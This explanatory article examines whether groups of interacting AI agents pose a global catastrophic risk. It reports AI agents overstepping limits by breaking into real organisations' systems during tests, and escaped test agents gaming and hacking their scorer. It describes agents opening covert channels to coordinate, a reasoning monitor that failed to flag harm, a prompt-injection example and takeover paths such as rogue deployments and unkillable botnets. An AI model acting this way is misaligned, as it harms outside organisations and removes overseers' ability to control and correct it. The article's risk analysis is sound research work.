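# Interacting autonomous AI systems as a global catastrophic risk

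## What interacting autonomous AI systems are and what counts as a global catastrophe

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, program code or an email account. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Companies released most of the well-known agents in 2024 and 2025, and people now use them to write software, answer customers' questions and trade assets. As agents become more common, they interact with each other more often. Some researchers think that large groups of agents could cause a global catastrophe, by failing or by acting together, even if nobody intended harm. Others think the evidence falls well short of justifying this worry.

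An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. "Swarm" is an informal term for a large group of agents that work at the same time and influence one another.

### Agents, generality and autonomy

A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent keeps working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Australia's industry department, describes this process as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back in.

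Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a dinner for eight friends next Friday. Without being given a list of steps, the agent reads the person's calendar, searches for restaurants with a big enough table, fills in a booking form and emails the guests. If the first restaurant is full, it tries another.

This agent is general if the same system could also tidy a tax spreadsheet or repair a website. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars also act and observe in a loop, but each does only one kind of job. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, counted a system as general only if it could handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

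Autonomy is the degree to which an agent can choose and carry out actions without a person's approval. An agent that checks with its user before sending every email has little autonomy. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from the user making the decisions to the user only watching. At the end of 2025, chat assistants were mostly at the lower three levels. Agents that operate a web browser were at the top two, and their users had few chances to intervene during a task.

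An agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings, not just on the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) looked at Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission for each action. New users switched off all manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, but the data can't show how closely anyone was watching.

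Operators can also limit what an agent reaches by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes sandboxing as a way to contain mistakes. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 agents they surveyed. Some of the other 21 may well have been isolated too, since the survey relied mainly on what companies publish.

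### How agents interact

Agents interact when one of them affects what another does or knows. The simplest way is by direct message. The dinner agent might write to the restaurant's booking agent, and the two might agree on half past seven. Coding products already do something similar when one agent splits up a job and hands the parts to several worker agents.

Agents can also affect each other through a shared environment, without communicating. If thousands of dinner-booking agents search the same site on a Friday afternoon, each table that one of them books becomes unavailable to the others, even if none has any information about the rest. The shared environment could also be a market, a network or a body of code. Reid and colleagues note that inside companies, agents working for different employees may interact through a document or calendar that both can edit.

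Copies of one model can also interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Each instance counts as a separate agent, with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Like different models, copies need messages or a shared environment to affect each other. But if one dinner agent misreads a badly designed booking form, its copies may well misread it in the same way.

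*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which five instances of the same model worked on coding problems. Each had a private workspace and a separate conversation history, and worked at its own pace. When the researchers supplied a message board, the instances could post text and read each other's posts.

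Agents sold under different brand names may also run on closely related models. Nearly all of the 30 agents surveyed by Staufer and colleagues relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

A swarm of agents differs from a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers under common direction. Interacting agents can run on machines that their operators own and pay for, and they can affect each other without anyone directing the group.

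### How widely people use agents, and what agents can reach

The number of users grew very fast in 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than software developers. In October, *Tibo的Codex翻盘记*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reported a combined total of over 40 million weekly users for Codex and a related product, ChatGPT for Work. That figure is second-hand and covers two products, so it doesn't show an eightfold rise in Codex users since June.

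Businesses have adopted agents more unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

People are also giving agents bigger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of Codex data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues for OpenAI, estimates that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task worth over eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold in 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agents that run side by side don't necessarily affect each other, so this is only weak evidence of interaction.

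The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that agents can work unattended on a problem "for hours, days". Typical runs were much shorter in Anthropic's measurements from the start of 2026. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A few months earlier, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand was under 25 minutes. These figures are most of a year old and leave out agents that ran without a person at the keyboard.

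Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions an AI agent takes, such as running a program or sending a message. Almost half concerned software engineering. The rest included retrieving patients' medical records and trading cryptocurrency, though Anthropic could not tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated. About 73% of the calls seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, seemed irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, so these shares are estimates.

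According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of advanced agents were also doing higher-stakes work by early 2025, including trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, though such groups were still relatively rare.

The evidence that people use agents widely is much stronger than the evidence that those agents interact widely. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026, and found that companies had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Consumers' agents were only starting to appear as users of companies' services. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 6 of the 30 agents supported a common standard for communicating with other agents, and all six were business products.

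### What counts as a global catastrophe

The usual starting point for defining a global catastrophic risk is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković use the term loosely for a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They admit that the term has no sharp definition and give rough bounds instead.

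| | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Does not count | 10,000 | 10 billion dollars |
| Counts | 10 million | 10 trillion dollars |

Either kind of damage is enough by itself, so a disaster that cost 10 trillion dollars would qualify even if it killed few people. A disaster can also qualify if some region of the world escapes it entirely. The two rows differ by a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately leave the range between them vague. If a group of agents caused 10 billion dollars in losses in an afternoon, that would not be a global catastrophe in this sense.

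Catastrophes of this size have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. They also observe that many kinds of disaster do much of their damage afterwards, through their effects on social order. Counting only the immediate losses can therefore miss much of the harm.

Existential risks are a much smaller subset of global catastrophic risks. They threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Black Death was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors' descendants recovered. Bostrom and Cirkovic stress that nobody can learn from an existential disaster and do better the next time. Someone can take the global catastrophic risk from AI agents seriously and still think extinction is very unlikely.

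Calling something a risk is also different from predicting that it will happen. Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike from craters and the orbits of known objects. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that many other risks lack such data, and that judgements about them have to rely on analogy and plausibility. Interacting AI agents are among these harder cases because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a probability.

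### The argument in five steps

The case for treating interacting agents as a global catastrophic risk runs as follows:

1. General agents gain access to important systems, such as financial markets, hospitals or power grids.
2. These agents interact, through messages or a shared environment, and many of them are copies of one model.
3. The interaction produces behaviour that testing each agent alone does not reveal.
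4. That behaviour can do harm faster than people can respond.
5. The harm can reach global scale and resist recovery.

The third step separates this argument from older worries about a single powerful AI system. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks from the research literature, describes the agents as possibly "individually safe but collectively dangerous". A developer could then test every agent properly and still miss the problem. In the fifth step, resisting recovery means that repair would be slow and difficult, but not necessarily impossible. If repair were impossible, the risk would be existential.

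Each step depends on the ones before it, so someone can find every step fairly likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. The 80% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real probabilities.

Those who fear that groups of agents could turn against their operators accept all five steps, and expect the hidden behaviour in step 3 to include cooperation against those operators. Those who fear that well-behaved agents could fail as a group also accept all five, but think step 3 requires only ordinary agents doing their jobs. Sceptics generally accept the first two steps and some version of the third, but doubt that the harm would outpace every human response or become global.

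## Misuse by people and risks from the AI systems themselves

None of the five steps in the argument requires anyone to intend harm, whereas most thinking about computer security starts from someone who does. In misuse, a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. Harm can also come from the AI systems themselves. A system may pursue something its developers and users did not want, which researchers call misalignment. Or many actors and systems may interact in harmful ways even though each works as intended, which researchers call structural risk.

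### The traditional security model

Security specialists usually start by considering an attacker's purpose, target and way in, then plan a defence around what the attacker is likely to try. Suppose a criminal wants to steal card numbers from a restaurant-booking site that runs on out-of-date software. The site's owner can update the software, store fewer card numbers or watch for logins at odd hours. The police can try to catch the thief, and the risk of arrest may deter others. Much of this depends on guessing what a thief would want and how much effort they would make.

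The model still fits when a person uses AI to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that AI will change what hostile actors want, but says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used agent software that security teams had built for mock attacks on their own systems. They ran it with cheap open models, or with models that resellers sold access to illegally. These agents searched more thoroughly than human attackers, worked faster and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice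 could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

US agencies reported similar attacks. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Attackers had used AI agents for several stages of a break-in, from scouting a target to copying its data. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI named no perpetrators and announced no arrests. The US cyber agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without a count, it's hard to judge how big the increase was.

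### When no person wants the harm

Now suppose the booking site goes down because thousands of dinner-booking agents retry a failed reservation at the same moment. This might look like an attack to the site's owner, but nobody targeted the site, so there is no one to arrest and no motive that would help predict what happens next. Blocking one agent would barely reduce the traffic. Each agent has permission to use the site and may be following its user's instructions exactly.

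Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that "threat modeling", a standard term for working out how a system might come to harm, implies a threat actor, and that some AI risks don't have one. Security agencies have started to account for such risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes advice from the NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries. They warn about agents that have too much access, behave unpredictably, or act faster than people can review, all of which can happen without an attacker.

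A faulty AI agent can be harder to handle than an ordinary fault, because it may treat a defence as an obstacle to finishing its task and look for a way around it, as an attacker would. Something like this happened in Anthropic's own security tests.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three incidents, and a later company assessment added the fourth.

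Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

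Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner intended the incidents. It was less clear whether the models were at fault, and Anthropic changed its mind about this. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment (the harness is the software around a model), and argued that the models had some reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that the behaviour was also misaligned. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued their task recklessly.

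The evidence for this second verdict is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate instances of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. An honest mistake doesn't explain these results very well. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

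Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records for a separate investigation. The company also searched roughly 481 million other transcripts and found no cases as serious as these four.

Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

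In all four of Anthropic's incidents, an instance of Claude was working alone. The incidents show that one agent can do real damage when no person wants it to, but they are not evidence about groups of agents.

### How researchers classify the risks

For some years, people who wrote about AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents, with accidents meaning harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a third kind, structural risk. The categories of misuse and accident both focus on the last step before the harm, where someone abused a system or a system misbehaved. A structural analysis also covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

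The European railway system may have helped to cause and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations, changing how one person or organisation behaves would barely change the risk. They also find structural causes behind apparently simple accidents. In a fatal 2018 crash, an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same commercial pressure.

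The article predates today's agents and is mostly about states and companies. Applying it to a swarm of agents is an extension, though a fairly natural one.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types by who is accountable for them, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

| Type | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for creating the technology |
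| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead |
| Criminal weaponisation | The creators intended harm and did not act for a state |
| State weaponisation | The creators intended harm and acted for a state |

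Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 2010 as their real-world example of diffusion of responsibility. Interactions between many companies' trading programs cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. To illustrate an effect that is bigger than expected, they imagine a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, who has a pleasant walk. If a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes terribly crowded. They conclude that how an AI system ought to behave depends partly on how many copies of it are running.

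Critch and Russell's questions are about creators, so they are awkward to apply when one company develops an agent and someone else runs it. The attackers of autumn 2026 used software that its creators had intended for defence. Critch and Russell classify the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as "bigger than expected", so some of these attacks might belong in that category even though criminals directed them.

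*The AI risk repository* avoids this problem by classifying risks separately by who or what caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. Its catalogue draws on 74 earlier frameworks. Of the risks with enough detail to classify, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, and the rest were unclear or came from the two interacting. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. These figures reflect what people have written about, not how likely or severe the risks are. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from multiple agents.

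Chin considers the number of agents separately from whether anyone intends harm. Chin suggests that companies address intentional harm by checking who their customers are and disrupting malicious use, and unintentional harm by studying past failures and making clearer who is accountable. For interacting agents, Chin suggests mapping which ones affect which others.

### A four-question test

These classifications overlap, and most of them say little about groups of agents. Four questions, which don't come from any of the published schemes, are a rough way to sort a particular case:

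1. Did a person want the harm?
2. Did the agent do what its user asked?
3. Would one agent alone have caused it?
4. Would repairing any one agent have prevented it?

The table applies them to four cases.

| Case | A person wanted the harm? | The agent did what its user asked? | One agent alone would have caused it? | Repairing any one agent would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by people using agents, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, attackers could switch tools |
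| Anthropic's four test incidents | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| An agent hijacked by hostile text | Yes, an outsider | No | Yes | Yes, for that agent |
| A market of agents that destabilises itself | No | Yes | No | No |

The autumn attacks are clear cases of misuse. Public warnings don't suggest that the attacks required several agents to interact. A model that refused to help would have stopped some attempts, but Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that "different tools come and go", and an attacker who loses one can switch to another.

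In the Anthropic incidents, the testers asked for a break-in, but the target was fictional. Better-behaved models would probably have avoided much of the damage. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Improving the models therefore seems to help, but it is far from a complete fix. Anthropic also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if its partner's test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

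The third case, which security specialists call prompt injection, arises because agents can mistake text in the web pages, emails and documents they read for instructions. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a restaurant's web page for visiting agents to forward their users' contacts to a stranger. As in ordinary misuse, a person intends the harm, but that person is an outsider and the user is a victim. Repairing one agent protects only its own user, because its copies stay vulnerable to the same text until the developer fixes the model they share.

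The market case is a structural risk because the harm comes from how the agents interact. Suppose thousands of trading agents each sell when prices fall, to protect their users' savings. Every agent does what its user asked, and together they turn a dip into a crash. If a developer changed one agent, the others would still sell. The flash crash is the nearest precedent, though the programs involved were much simpler than today's agents.

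One weakness of the test is that it isn't always clear what a user asked for. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems were in bounds, and Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. The first question also doesn't distinguish careless people from blameless ones. The answer would be "no" both for someone who had taken every precaution and for someone who released a swarm knowing that it could cause a disaster, but not wanting one. Critch and Russell would call the careless release wilful indifference.

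### Does the distinction hold up?

Misuse and risks from the AI systems themselves probably cannot stay separate. One reason is that a person can launch a group of agents that goes beyond its orders. A criminal might tell a hundred agents to steal from one bank, and they might bring down a payment system that many banks share, which the criminal did not intend. Something similar happened without malicious intent in the Anthropic incidents, where testers ordered an attack on a fictional target and the AI systems attacked real organisations.

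Expert surveys face the same difficulty. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. One category covered people deliberately using AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and another covered dangerous capabilities, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers concede that the two overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

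The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities over five years if nobody adopted new safeguards. This figure summarizes opinions, and an outcome could count as "catastrophic" if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Bostrom and Cirkovic set a much higher level for disasters that clearly count as global catastrophes.

Weak security also makes both kinds of harm easier, so fixing it helps keep out both criminals and stray agents. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Anthropic says Claude also used basic techniques to get into real systems. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the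 OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's.

Some restrictions on agents also work regardless of what causes the problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider how people might lose control of AI systems through either misalignment or malfunction. In both cases they recommend restricting where developers and operators deploy an agent, which tools it has and what it may do. The same restrictions would presumably limit the damage from a hijacked agent.

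Anthropic's own tests make the distinction between misuse and misaligned behaviour even less clear, because a filter for misuse did better at catching misaligned behaviour than a filter built for that purpose. Anthropic checked whether the two filters would have stopped the first three incidents. The misuse filter, which is meant to stop users from harming others with Claude, would have blocked all three. The other filter, which is meant to stop an agent's own unwanted actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

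But the exercises produced this result because they told Claude to attack something, which is what a misuse filter looks for. The filter would have much less to detect if an agent did damage while booking a dinner. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor can therefore fail even when an agent isn't trying to conceal anything, which, as far as Anthropic could tell, was the case here.

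The distinction also matters for deciding who is responsible. The attackers are clearly responsible for the autumn attacks, and the threat of prison might deter others like them. The developer and its testing partner are responsible for the test incidents, and they can train the model differently and seal off the test environment. In the market case, every operator can truthfully say its own agent worked properly. Saeri and colleagues found that experts put most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers, governments and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

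The distinction between misuse and risks from the AI systems themselves matters least for basic security, where the same measures help against people and agents, and most when well-behaved agents do harm together, because there is then no attacker to catch or faulty agent to repair. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that structural risks often call for shared rules and institutions that change many actors' behaviour at once. Critch and Russell go further and argue that the world will eventually need institutions able to monitor how computer systems interact globally, because individual companies might be unable to notice a harmful pattern.

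## The view that groups of agents could turn against the people running them

Some researchers and company leaders think a group of agents could start working against its operators, who might then be unable to stop it. Older versions of this worry were mostly about a single, extremely capable AI system. Groups became the focus in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other in a security test found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together.

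The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They all disagree about how bad the outcome would be, but their view requires only that agents keep pursuing something their operators don't want and help each other do it, not that the agents hate anyone.

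### Amodei's inference and forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei infers that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage".

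The July agents were willing to break into other people's systems, but they were not capable enough to do great harm. The inference is that later agents could do far more harm without being any more hostile, if they are just as willing to break in and much more capable.

Amodei then forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like this might be able to seize computers across the whole internet and hold them in a lasting botnet, and thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay appeared on 12 September 2026 and was reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), so the window runs from about March to September 2027. The damage estimate falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic leave vague, though Amodei expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

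News coverage tended to make this sound firmer than it was. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported a warning that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now". Amodei presented it as a worry about what a swarm could be capable of, not a prediction that one would try. That makes the forecast hard to check, because the capability may have arrived even if September 2027 passes without a takeover.

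Amodei gives such a short window because AI progress is accelerating, which he attributes mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also rejects the idea that what happened in July was one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The idea of an internet takeover is rather vague. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions attacks on electricity grids, water, transport and banks.

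### How a group could get out of control

The feared path has six steps. The July agents got through some version of the first five, while the sixth rests mostly on argument.

The agents first need a way to communicate. Copies of a model in separate sandboxes aren't supposed to affect each other, but they may share infrastructure, and anything that one agent can change and another can read can carry a message. In July, one agent realised this and set up a message board, which others then found. A large group needs only one member to find such a channel. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one and their attempts were independent, a thousand agents would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still higher than a single agent's. A group can also have spare channels. Wijk, Cotra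 and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the July agents used several message boards, and that the main one wasn't the first.

Next, the agents have to adopt a common aim, which can be quite mundane. Cotra explained in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*) that many of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake and that training had made the agents very persistent. These agents all stood to gain from a way to fool the automated scorer, so nobody had to persuade them to share that aim.

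In a group, the behaviour of others can also give a hesitant agent a reason to continue. The newsletter Against Moloch, in an item on Redwood Research's *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk*, quotes an agent that noted that an attack was outside its task, then went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical, but thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

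A developer who tested each agent alone would not see how it behaves when hundreds of others are already breaking the rules. But it's uncertain how much the others' example changed the agents' behaviour, because the reasoning an agent writes down isn't always what drives its actions.

The third step is to pool what the agents learn, which gives the group a memory. A single agent's knowledge usually disappears when its run ends, unless someone saves it. Messages on the July board stayed even when a reset erased part of an agent's own record, and new agents could continue work that others had started.

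Shared memory also makes it worthwhile for an agent to run experiments that could wreck its own task, because other agents can use what it learns even if it no longer can. Some July agents volunteered for such experiments, and others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take the risk. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

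The fourth step is to divide the work. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Running agents in parallel mostly adds speed. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared swarms with single agents by counting the tokens, or small pieces of text, that they processed. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, so each member used half as many as the single agent and the job could in theory take half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents was equivalent to giving one agent only 3 to 5 times as many tokens, because agents get in each other's way as people do.

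*n* agents do about *n*^λ times as much work as one, where λ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If this held for a thousand agents, which is a big extrapolation, they could do a month of one agent's work in somewhere between six hours and a little over a day. An operator who checks on the agents every morning might find the work already finished. But the July agents sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

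In the fifth step, the group outlasts any single agent. When the agent that founded the July board met a newer agent with the same task, it handed over its research, and the newer agent became the coordinator. Switching off one agent, even an important one, therefore doesn't necessarily end the project. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) borrow Patel's description of the summer's swarms as a series of secret "civilizations" that were wiped out and began again.

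However, the July group was less robust than this suggests. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time on 12 July, including those of all the central attack coordinators the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. The group could survive the loss of a few members, but it depended on OpenAI to keep most of them running.

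The sixth step would remove that dependence by giving the group computers and money that its operator can't cut off. Aguirre told ABC News that an AI system willing to bend the rules could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines. The system might pay for the service itself, or the people paying might not notice it. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. The system could then spread by hacking more hardware or acquiring money such as Bitcoin. A group adds redundancy here too, because people would have to find every copy to shut it down, and any copy they missed could start again.

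This step is much harder than the others. An agent needs a model to run on, so it would have to copy its own model out of the developer's systems or settle for a freely available one. The July agents did gain the use of an outside computer, but running some code on that computer is very different from running the model on it.

### Taking over from inside an AI company

Cotra describes a way that agents could turn against an AI company without leaving its computers. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she said in August that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. A rogue deployment is a hidden group of agents running on the company's own computers without permission.

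Such a group could then weaken the company's security and monitoring to protect itself. The company, unaware, would keep supplying computing power and training better models. The group could recruit those models and try to align them with its own interests. As staff handed over more of their work, the group might gain control of the company's operations and the development of its future AI. By then governments and militaries might also depend on these systems, and the group could seize physical power.

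The six-month forecast covers only the first stage. Cotra considers the rest plausible but gives no date for it. Amodei's botnet would threaten everyone's computers from outside, and defenders would have a chance of seeing it. On Cotra's path, the group's operator pays for its computers and improves its models, which makes the sixth step much easier. The hard part for the group is staying hidden for months from people who have every reason to look.

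Cotra feels that the July incident was more than halfway from the AI cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full takeover. She is judging how alarming the behaviour was and doesn't mean that a takeover is 50% likely.

### How likely the advocates think a catastrophe is

Published estimates vary a lot, partly because they answer different questions. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement. *'Warning shots' for AI* gives the view of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

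| Who | What they think could happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A swarm becomes able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months from September 2026 |
| Cotra | Agents become able to run a rogue deployment inside an AI company | Likely within 6 months of August 2026 |
| Shlegeris, in Wennerberg | Misaligned AI prevents people from living normally, through death, enslavement, war or other damage | Maybe 20% within a year of November 2026 |
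| Hubinger, in Wennerberg | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within a decade |
| Soares, in Gioino | Humanity has less than ten years left | Better than even |
| 80,000 Hours | Loss of control causes a global catastrophe | Possible within 1 to 10 years |

Only the first two estimates are specifically about agents or swarms gaining a dangerous ability. The other four cover misaligned AI of any kind, which might be a single system. All six are judgements by individuals or organisations.

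### The premises that carry the weight

Amodei's inference depends on misalignment not shrinking much as capability grows, though the danger would still increase if misalignment shrank a little. If better training halved the chance that a swarm goes wrong, but greater capability made the resulting damage ten times worse, the expected damage would still be five times higher.

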